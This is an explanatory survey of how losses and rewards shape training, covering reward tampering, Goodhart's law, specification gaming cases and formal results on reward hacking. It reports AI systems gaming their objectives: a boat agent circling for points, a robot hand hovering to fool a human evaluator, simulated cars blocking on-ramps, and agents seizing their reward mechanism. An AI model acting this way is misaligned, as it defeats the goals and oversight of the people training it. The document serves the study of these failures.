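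Korbak and colleagues argue that RL with a KL penalty works because it matches the model to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without this matching leads to collapse. Matching also works without RL, as in generative distributional control, which gets comparable results by fitting a model to a target distribution. This method averages over samples from the target, whereas penalised RL averages over the model's own outputs. Supervised training also averages over samples from its target, which is the training set.

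Defining a target also lets developers choose the behaviour they want separately from the training method. For example, to stop a chatbot swearing, they can define the target as the original model with all texts containing swear words removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. If they used plain RL with one point for every clean text, a model that repeated a single clean sentence would get the maximum score.

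The target being matched can still be wrong, however. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is a proxy, and that a language model can exploit its errors. Their theory also doesn't explain why, in some experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a result about where training converges only suggests what happens in practice. It cites experiments in which training with an explicit KL penalty produced more proxy reward than stopping at the same KL divergence without one, but no more true reward.

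### Floors and ceilings

Average log loss has a lower limit, which is 0.611 nats in the 70/30 example. A model's loss exceeds this limit by the KL divergence between the data and the model's predictions. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 exceeds it by 0.154 nats. The limit is zero when every question has only one possible answer. For ordinary text, nobody knows the exact limit, but it can't be below zero.

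Some rewards have a known maximum, just as some losses have a known minimum. One example is a reward of one point for a correct answer. Other rewards, such as profit or the points in a boat race, have no known maximum. When a loss is close to its known minimum, the developer can tell that little improvement is left. An unexpectedly high score in the boat race could mean that the model raced better or that it exploited a loophole.

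Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) rely on this property in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. Its training loss would reach zero only when the network's output equalled one particular probability, so more computing power would bring the output closer to that probability. They argue that with a reward, more computing power can instead lead to high-scoring behaviour that nobody intended.

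A low loss on the training examples doesn't guarantee good performance on new ones, because the model may have memorised the examples. Bengio and colleagues compare this overfitting to what happens when people optimise any imperfect measure too hard. They propose to reduce overfitting in their own design by training on large amounts of synthetic data.

### Access to the mechanism that computes the objective

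An objective is a formula, but a physical computer has to calculate its value and store the result. If an RL agent's actions can affect that computer, the agent could tamper with its reward. If it tries this during training and succeeds, training makes the tampering more likely. Bengio and colleagues compare the agent to a bear that a trainer rewards with fish for doing tricks. The bear does the tricks as a cub, but once it is strong enough, it can take the fish.

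A model that learns to predict stored text can't interfere with its loss during training. It outputs a list of probabilities, which a program compares with a token already in the dataset. The list can't alter the token or the program, so gradient descent can't favour models that interfere. The same applies to imitation learning in general, and to training in which a person judges each proposed step before anyone carries it out.

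The distinction between fitting data and maximising a score doesn't apply to every loss. If a model chooses actions and learns by predicting their measured consequences, its actions can affect the measurements, so its loss is as exposed to tampering as a reward would be. A model trained to imitate people could also tamper with its training once someone connects it to tools, because it has learned to behave like a person who would, even though tampering never lowered its loss.

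### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues base their proposal on a definition of an agent as something with intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals, meaning "preferring one environmental outcome to another". They claim that a system needs all three to pose the risks of humans losing control that concern them, and they aim to remove the goals and limit the ability to act.

A chess program has a goal, because it prefers winning to losing. On this view, a classifier trained on log loss has no goal, because the observations alone determine its best output. Weighting some examples more than others can introduce a preference. If the B examples counted double in the 70/30 dataset, the best forecast for A would fall from 70% to 54%, even though A would be just as common.

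They still don't regard ordinary language models as safe. People have goals, and some lie or seek power, so a model that imitates their writing can reproduce those tendencies. A good predictor of text also predicts what someone would write, whether or not it is true. The sentence "AI will never surpass humans" could be a very likely continuation of an article and still be false.

The Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories about the causes of the data, and an inference machine would use them to give the probability of an answer to a question. The data would record only that someone wrote a sentence. The sentence's truth would be one possible cause of their writing it, alongside their motives.

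The system would also average over theories. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and one gives an action a 90% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. The average is 45%. Ordinary training to minimise a loss may settle on just one of the theories, and if it settles on the second, the trained model will predict no harm. Bengio and colleagues compare this to reward maximisation, which can settle on any one high-scoring policy.

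The remedy Bengio and colleagues suggest, generative flow networks (GFlowNets), also uses rewards. A GFlowNet learns to sample outputs in proportion to their reward, so if the only two possible outputs had rewards of 7 and 3, they would appear 70% and 30% of the time. Their distinction only roughly coincides with the one between losses and rewards, because a reward can be used to train a model to match a distribution, and minimising a loss can lead a model to commit to a single explanation.

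The Scientist AI is a research plan. It depends on inference methods that researchers had used only for short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading language models. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and following its answers.

### Hallucination under both kinds of training

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to both stages of training. Their argument about pretraining applies even if the training text contains no errors.

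Birthdays are a simple case, because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. If someone's birthday is missing from the training text, the best a model can do is give each of 365 dates the same probability. These probabilities express its uncertainty correctly. But when the model writes an answer, it samples one date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid the error, but it would have a high loss, because the text it has to match contains dates.

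Kalai and colleagues prove a general result by turning a language model into a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They show that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms. One of these terms measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from actual frequencies. Minimising log loss keeps this term small, because if it were large, scaling the probabilities of the statements above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss.

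The result implies a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once to estimate how much remained unseen.

Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable. A system could look up answers in a database and otherwise reply "I don't know", though its output would match ordinary text poorly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by other researchers that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. The two claims are compatible if declining to answer doesn't count as a hallucination.

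Later training could teach models to admit uncertainty, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used this grading.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy despite making almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer added a point and each error subtracted one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

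Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 70% sure would expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points from guessing, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure should answer. The model is still maximising a score, but guessing no longer always raises its expected score.

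Their proof concerns the best strategy for taking a test. The claim that benchmarks explain why hallucination persists is a further inference, because benchmark scores are not necessarily training rewards, though developers have reason to aim for good ones. Some evidence about RL itself comes from GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after RL. Human graders may also contribute. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people comparing answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and models trained on their choices learn to sound confident even when unsure. The paper includes DPO in this criticism, although DPO minimises a loss.

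### Predictors that influence their own data

The case for prediction assumes that predictions don't change later data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they can, because people act on forecasts. Suppose a trusted system puts the chance of a bank run at 2%, so depositors stay calm and the chance really is 2%. If the system had put it at 95%, they would have panicked and the chance would have been 95%. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should give. Their average log losses are 0.10 and 0.20 nats, and training that could compare the two would favour the first only because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues would train on a fixed dataset and ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system has no influence.

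Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when a predictor takes advantage of its influence on later data. A predictor trained on independent examples from a fixed source gains nothing by trying to change its data. When its predictions affect later examples, changing the data can reduce its loss, but whether it learns to do so depends on the training method.

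In the simplest experiment, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best guess for both is zero. However, if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of one, always guessing zero gives an average loss of 2. Always guessing zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to the loss on the second but removes the loss on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

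Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to manipulate the next number, because each update follows only the slope of the current loss. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned the manipulation, even though the loss function was the same.

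In a companion experiment that used a reward, an agent played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the agent half a point immediately and gained it one point at the next step. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was never to cooperate. The agent learned this behaviour with plain REINFORCE, but it often cooperated with population-based training. In 10 of 30 runs, agents trained with Q-learning, another RL algorithm, mostly cooperated without any outer selection, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

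Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learned, by supervised training, to predict which article each user would click. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in its topic and changed how likely they were to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. Some shift was unavoidable in the simulation, so the relevant result is how much population-based training added. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely removed the problem in the two simple experiments but not in the recommender.

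These experiments suggest that the important distinction is whether a system's outputs can influence its later data and whether training selects for the results of that influence. Pretraining once on stored text gives a model no such influence. If a developer retrains a model every month on its conversations with users, the model's answers affect its future training data, even if every update minimises a log loss. Gradient descent within each month may ignore this influence, but a developer who keeps whichever version scores best over several months is selecting for its results.

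## The view that any written objective departs from the goal when optimised hard

On a third view, the danger lies in writing down a number to stand for what someone wants, whether training minimises that number as a loss or maximises it as a reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes optimisation as amplifying small differences between what people say they want and what they actually want. An objective that looks accurate at first can therefore become misleading once a system optimises it hard enough.

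### A boat race and a summariser

CoastRunners is a computer game in which players race boats around a course. They earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no direct reward for progress. Researchers at OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they added the game to an internal benchmark for RL systems. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

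Krakovna and colleagues treat the points as an example of reward shaping, in which a designer gives rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best, and here hitting the same targets repeatedly earned more than finishing.

One way to avoid writing a formula is to learn the reward from people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this method to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Paid labellers picked the best of four summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 60,000 of these judgements, then used it in RL with a KL penalty.

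The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its output to the human-written summaries in the datasets, by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts and 84% to 16% for news. But they preferred a cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the text, over the trained model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

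Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and they told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. When they checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 and 29 of the copying model's to be accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The first explanation doesn't cover why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written ones. For that, Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, because it is much faster to check than the content.

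The training had worked by the available measure, which was how labellers judged the final summaries. These labellers came from the same workforce that had supplied the training data, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a test can't show whether the labellers' judgements capture what anyone cares about. Replacing the reward with a loss would not have helped. The DPO loss, applied to the same judgements, has the same optimum as penalised RL, so it would also have favoured copying.

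Victoria Krakovna keeps a public list of cases where a system games its objective. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced it, restricts the list to clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. By 2020 the list had about 60 entries. In one case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and an object so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. The list includes RL agents and evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the highest-scoring candidates. This variety suggests that the problem isn't specific to one training algorithm. Because the list records only failures, it can't show how often they happen.

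### Four ways a measure fails

People call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four with height and basketball.

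*Regressional* failure happens whenever a proxy equals the goal plus random error. Choosing the highest scores then favours large errors as well as real quality. If quality and error vary independently and by the same amount, a candidate who scores four points above average is expected to be only two points better than average. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably be a worse player than the best player who is 6′3″. No inexact measure avoids this problem, but it is mild, because the candidate with the highest score still has the highest expected quality.

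In *extremal* failure, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Or suppose the goal is x − x²/100, and someone who has only seen values of x between 0 and 5 uses x as a proxy. Within that range the two never differ by more than 0.25, but the goal peaks at 25 when x is 50 and falls back to zero when x is 100. *Goodhart Taxonomy* puts many cases of overfitting in this category, and overfitting is a familiar result of minimising a loss.

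*Causal* failure happens when someone raises a proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball after noticing that basketball players are tall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

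In *adversarial* failure, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this effect in its own experiments, because its models weren't capable enough to manipulate their proxy, but it warned that its measured trends might not hold for more capable models.

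Several mechanisms can operate at once. The boat race looks like an extremal failure, since the agent stayed where a player trying to win would have no reason to stay. The summariser is closer to a causal failure, because labellers treated copying as a sign of a good summary and the model learned to copy.

The mechanisms also differ in how much harm they do. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are in the measure. Top scores still mostly reflect the goal if such errors are rare enough, but if they are common, a top score is more likely to come from an error, and further optimisation can harm the goal.

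*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under general conditions, that as a proxy is optimised harder, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The paper calls this theorem the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although the theorem allows the true reward to keep rising. The claim that every written objective eventually departs from the goal therefore needs further assumptions.

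### When optimising a proxy can do no harm

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask what conditions a proxy must meet for optimising it to be completely safe. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Ties don't count as opposite, so an unhackable proxy may rate two policies equally even if one has a higher expected true reward.

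"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point, but the robot earns points only for the attic and the bedroom. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can never earn more points by cleaning fewer rooms, so this proxy is unhackable. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

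A proxy can also fail by ignoring how much each room is worth. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 points, the same proxy scores a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, higher than a clean kitchen.

The safe proxies in this example depend on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Modern policies are stochastic, meaning they assign probabilities to the actions in each state, and Skalse and colleagues prove a much stricter result for these. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, then either at least one of them gives every policy the same value, or the two rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract leaves out the second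 possibility.) The theorem also holds for many smaller sets, including the set of all policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed distance of the maximum, so ruling out policies that do badly on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

In a single-step task, two rewards that rank all policies identically can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Those changes are already harmless under the sign-reversal view. By the theorem, a non-trivial proxy that differs from the goal in any other way therefore cannot be perfectly safe.

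The cleaning robot shows why randomness matters so much. Suppose the robot can toss a weighted coin each morning to decide whether to clean all three rooms or none. By changing the coin's weight, it can get any average reward between the worst and the best, on both the proxy and the true reward. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0, the same as never cleaning. Its true reward is 1, the same as cleaning all three rooms one day in three.

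Cleaning everything one day in six falls between these. Switching to it from kitchen-only cleaning raises the expected proxy reward from 0 to 0.33 and lowers the expected true reward from 1 to 0.5. The same construction works whenever a policy matches one coin weight on the proxy and a different one on the true reward. It fails only if every policy matches the same weight on both, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically. If no policy is best under both rewards, the construction isn't needed, because the two rewards rank their respective best policies in opposite orders.

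This argument applies only to a robot that can commit to a plan at the start. For policies that choose afresh at every step, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing slopes. If the possible policies were laid out on a map, the proxy might rise most steeply to the east and the true reward to the north-east. A small step to the south-south-east would then raise the proxy slightly and lower the true reward. Some step has this effect wherever the proxy and the true reward rise most steeply in different directions.

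The slope argument applies to any smooth objective, including log loss. Unless a loss and the intended goal always improve in exactly the same direction, some small change to the model lowers the loss but makes the model worse at what its designers want. The same is true when training maximises a reward.

The result changes for a finite list of policies, such as all the ways the cleaning robot can choose rooms without randomness. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a list always has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies an exception they had missed, when the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on a single line.

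The most hackable proxy is the true reward with its sign reversed, because it reverses every preference between policies. (A coding error once reversed the sign of the reward in one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs.) Yet the definition also counts a proxy as hackable if it misorders only a few nearly equal policies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable isn't enough to determine whether the policy it produces will be beneficial or detrimental, let alone catastrophic.

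### Objectives that leave something out

Small errors in a proxy can be harmless, but some kinds of error may reliably do damage. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study objectives that omit something people care about. Such omissions are hard to avoid. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to a business contract, which rarely covers everything that matters to both sides. Some contract terms are too costly to enforce, and engineers can likewise implement only some of the rewards they might want.

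In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The model represents limited attention and screen space by capping the sum of the squares of these four numbers at 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer uses a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement.

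For example, suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 units each of diversity and well-being.

| State | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Equal amounts | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first gains in the proxy are worthwhile because revenue and engagement were low. After that, each gain harms diversity and well-being more than it helps, and the system ends up worse than it started.

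The damage is limited in this example, because pushing diversity or well-being below zero frees no more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. For every level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. At least one attribute omitted from the proxy must also be able to fall far enough. Then a robot that keeps improving its proxy will eventually push the true value below any given level, however low. This holds for any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes, and for any optimisation algorithm.

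Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition on possible states holds, since the more people have of one attribute, the less they gain from trading away another for more of it. Without them, the result can fail. Suppose there are only two attributes, each worth one point per unit, and the robot can always exchange a unit of one for a unit of the other. It can then raise one forever at the expense of the other without changing the total.

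The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the robot is free to alter whatever the proxy omits. If the robot holds the omitted attributes at their starting values, optimising a suitable proxy does no harm. Revising the proxy regularly can also lead to steady improvement, provided that the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond.

### Possible harm and likely harm

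Skalse and colleagues' theorem proves that some change that raises the proxy would lower the true reward, but not that training will make that change. On the map where the proxy rises to the east and the true reward to the north-east, gradient ascent on the proxy steps due east, which raises both. Such small steps lower the true reward only where the two slopes point more than 90 degrees apart. A proxy can therefore be hackable everywhere, and following it can still raise the true reward for much of training.

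Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and describe their definition as arguably too strict. Their main concern is that it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence against the proxy, even when training is very unlikely to reach them, such as a robot solving climate change by accident while learning to wash dishes. Simple behaviours of this kind are more worrying, because they could appear early in training and lead designers to trust a proxy that later fails. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future definitions should account for how likely training is to encounter each policy.

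As evidence of how often reward hacking occurs, they cite experiments in which other researchers hand-built proxies for nine settings and found hacking in five. They wrote in 2022 that developers, with some care, had usually been able to avoid it in practice. By 2025, METR was reporting reward hacking, broadly defined, in leading language models.

Skalse and colleagues regard some kinds of training as less risky than others. Their suggested alternatives to maximising a reward include imitation learning, which usually minimises a loss. OpenAI made a similar suggestion after the boat race, because most people would try to complete the course and an agent that imitated them would do the same. But the demonstrations have to reflect the right goal, which Amazon's past hiring decisions failed to do.

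Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking meant to fit realistic cases. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the goal under ordinary behaviour, which they call the base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces. The true reward with its sign reversed doesn't qualify, because its correlation is −1. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

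One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under a base policy modelled on human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them on the ramps stopped. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

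The true reward also fell below the base policy's in the other four environments. One of these used a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Three of the five environments came from an earlier study of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits known cases, but not how common such cases are. Laidlaw and colleagues also use the definition to design a different penalty for drifting from the base policy.

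Under this definition, the boat agent was reward hacking if human play is the base policy and people with higher scores also tended to race better. The summariser's base policy would be the language model before fine-tuning. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of that model's summaries in each of two datasets and found only 6 accurate in each, compared with 26 and 29 after training. If accuracy is the true reward, the summariser was not reward hacking, even though it learned to copy text that its designers wanted it to summarise.

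## When a change of sign, offset or scale changes what is learned

Multiplying an objective by a positive number or adding a constant never changes which policy is best, provided every policy's total score changes in the same way. But programmers usually edit the reward for one step, the weight on one sampled answer or one term of a sum rather than the total score, and these edits can change different policies' totals in different ways. Any of them can make training go wrong, even if the reward measures exactly what its designers want.

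### Tasks that can end early or late

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal worth 10 points and one step from an exit worth nothing, and it also receives a fixed reward c for each step. Walking to the goal earns 10 + 5c and taking the exit earns c, so the goal is better than the exit when c is above −2.5. With c at 0 the totals are 10 and 0, and with c at −1 they are 5 and −1, so the agent goes to the goal in both cases. With c at −3 they are −5 and −3, so the agent takes the exit. With c at +1 the goal earns 15, but every extra step adds another point, so the agent does best by never finishing.

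Adding a constant to the reward at every step adds that constant times the number of steps to the total, which is harmless only if every policy takes the same number of steps. Reversing the sign alone is safe. An agent that minimises a cost of 3 per step, with a cost of −10 at the goal, takes the exit just as the reward-maximising agent does. But a programmer who prefers positive numbers might define the reward as 1 minus the cost, which also adds 1 to the reward at every step and so can change what the agent learns.

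The equivalence holds again if the agent keeps receiving the constant c at every step after the episode ends. With discounting, this adds the same finite amount to every policy's total. Ordinary code stops counting rewards when the episode ends, which is equivalent to giving a reward of zero at every later step. Whether continuing is better than stopping therefore depends on how the remaining rewards compare with zero.

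In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this problem in a family of imitation methods that use RL. In these methods, a discriminator network estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than the learner, and the learner earns more reward for steps with a higher D. One common reward formula is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Another is log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, so they rank steps in the same order, but they differ in whether taking a step is better than having finished.

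In one of their examples, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner returns to state 1 once before finishing. The best possible discriminator gives a D of 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With the positive formula and a discount of 0.99 per step, the expert's path gets a total reward of 1.78 and the detour gets 2.44, so the learner does better by looping than by copying the expert exactly. The negative formula instead penalises every step, so the learner can do better by ending the episode early in tasks where the expert keeps going.

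The constant alone can be enough to train an agent. Kostrikov and colleagues trained one on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the agent earned the same 0.69 points for every step and saw no demonstrations. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than supervised training on the expert's actions. Someone who saw only the score might have thought the agent had learned from the expert.

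The same formula failed on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to quickly reach a block or push one block next to another. Given 600 human demonstrations, the agent did not learn to imitate them at all. To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues marked the state after the end of an episode and let the discriminator assign it a reward too. Ending early then earns a high reward only if the expert also ended early. With this change, the agent quickly learned both tasks.

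### Offsets on data from another policy

In single-answer tasks, episode length isn't an issue, and subtracting the average reward leaves the average policy-gradient step unchanged. The reason is that probabilities always add up to one:

Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

A constant offset b, called a baseline when subtracted, contributes b times the sum Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a), which is zero only because the weights π(a) are the model's own probabilities. If the answers come from another policy μ, such as an older version of the model, the sum becomes Σ μ(a) · ∇log π(a), which is usually not zero. This is the supervised step for imitating μ, so adding b to every reward adds b times an imitation step, and subtracting b pushes the model away from μ's answers.

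For example, suppose a model with one logit answers a question correctly half the time, but the stored answers come from an older version that was right only 20% of the time. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average step is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which improves the model. Adding 0.5 to both rewards changes the average step to 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05, which makes the model worse. Continued training on the stored answers with these higher rewards would lower its accuracy to 43%. If the model had written the answers itself, the average step would have been 0.25 with either set of rewards.

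Developers often train a model on answers from a slightly older version of it, because they generate answers in parallel with training or reuse them to save computation (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, 2025). According to *ASymPO* (2026), when generation and training run at different speeds, the weights on good and bad answers in a group still add up to zero, but their effects on the loss no longer cancel, and training becomes unstable.

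Some researchers use the offset deliberately. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) treat the baseline as a tunable setting and study the range of methods between off-policy RL and supervised fine-tuning. They set it below the average reward to put more weight on successes, because a model has little to learn from another model's mistakes if it would rarely make them itself. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline amounts to adding a term that trains the model to imitate the older policy's answers.

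Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) explain in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* why such a term can help. A model that learns from a fixed dataset may overestimate answers that are rare in the data, and the imitation term keeps it close to answers the data cover. Cao et al. prove that with a suitably lowered baseline, the trained model does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. Without the lowered baseline, their guarantee requires the data to cover every policy the model could become.

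They also show that under a KL penalty, the baseline has one correct value, which is what every answer is worth at the best policy (0.717 in the earlier yes-or-no example). Subtracting this value makes every weight zero at the best policy, so training on any data leaves that policy unchanged. Subtracting any other value pushes the policy towards the data or away from them.

Multiplying each stored answer's weight by π(a)/μ(a) also makes the offset cancel, because it corrects for the difference between how often the current model and the old one produce that answer. In the example above, the factor is 2.5 for right answers and 0.625 for wrong ones. For long answers, the factor is a product over many tokens and can become very large. If the current model makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as probable as the old one did, the factor is about 13,800, so a few answers can dominate the estimate.

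### Raising and lowering log-probabilities

The logarithm of a probability is at most 0 but has no lower bound. Training that raises the log-probability of a good answer can improve the objective only until the probability reaches 1. If training instead lowers the log-probability of a bad answer, each tenfold reduction in probability, such as from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%, lowers the loss by another 2.3 nats, without limit. Reversing the sign of the usual supervised loss therefore leaves it with no minimum.

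Expected reward doesn't have this problem. If a wrong answer earns −1, avoiding it completely gains at most one point. Training on the model's own answers also weakens the push against a wrong answer as it becomes rare, because the model seldom produces it and so is seldom pushed further away from it. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 1%, so that its log-probability falls at a rate of 0.99 as its logit falls. On-policy, it appears about once in a hundred attempts, and the average push is 0.0099. If it makes up half of a stored dataset, the average push is 0.495, 50 times as strong, and this push grows slightly as the answer's probability approaches zero.

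Le Roux and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They generated 16 answers to each training problem with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and trained the model on them with rewards of +1 and −1 and no KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end most of its outputs were degenerate and never stated an answer in the required form.

Adding one to these rewards and then halving them gives 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. In on-policy training, this change only halves the average step. On stored data, it removes the wrong answers from training, so the model gets supervised fine-tuning on the right ones and can't collapse in this way. Le Roux and colleagues found such training stable, but its accuracy was substantially lower than that of a method that also learned from the wrong answers.

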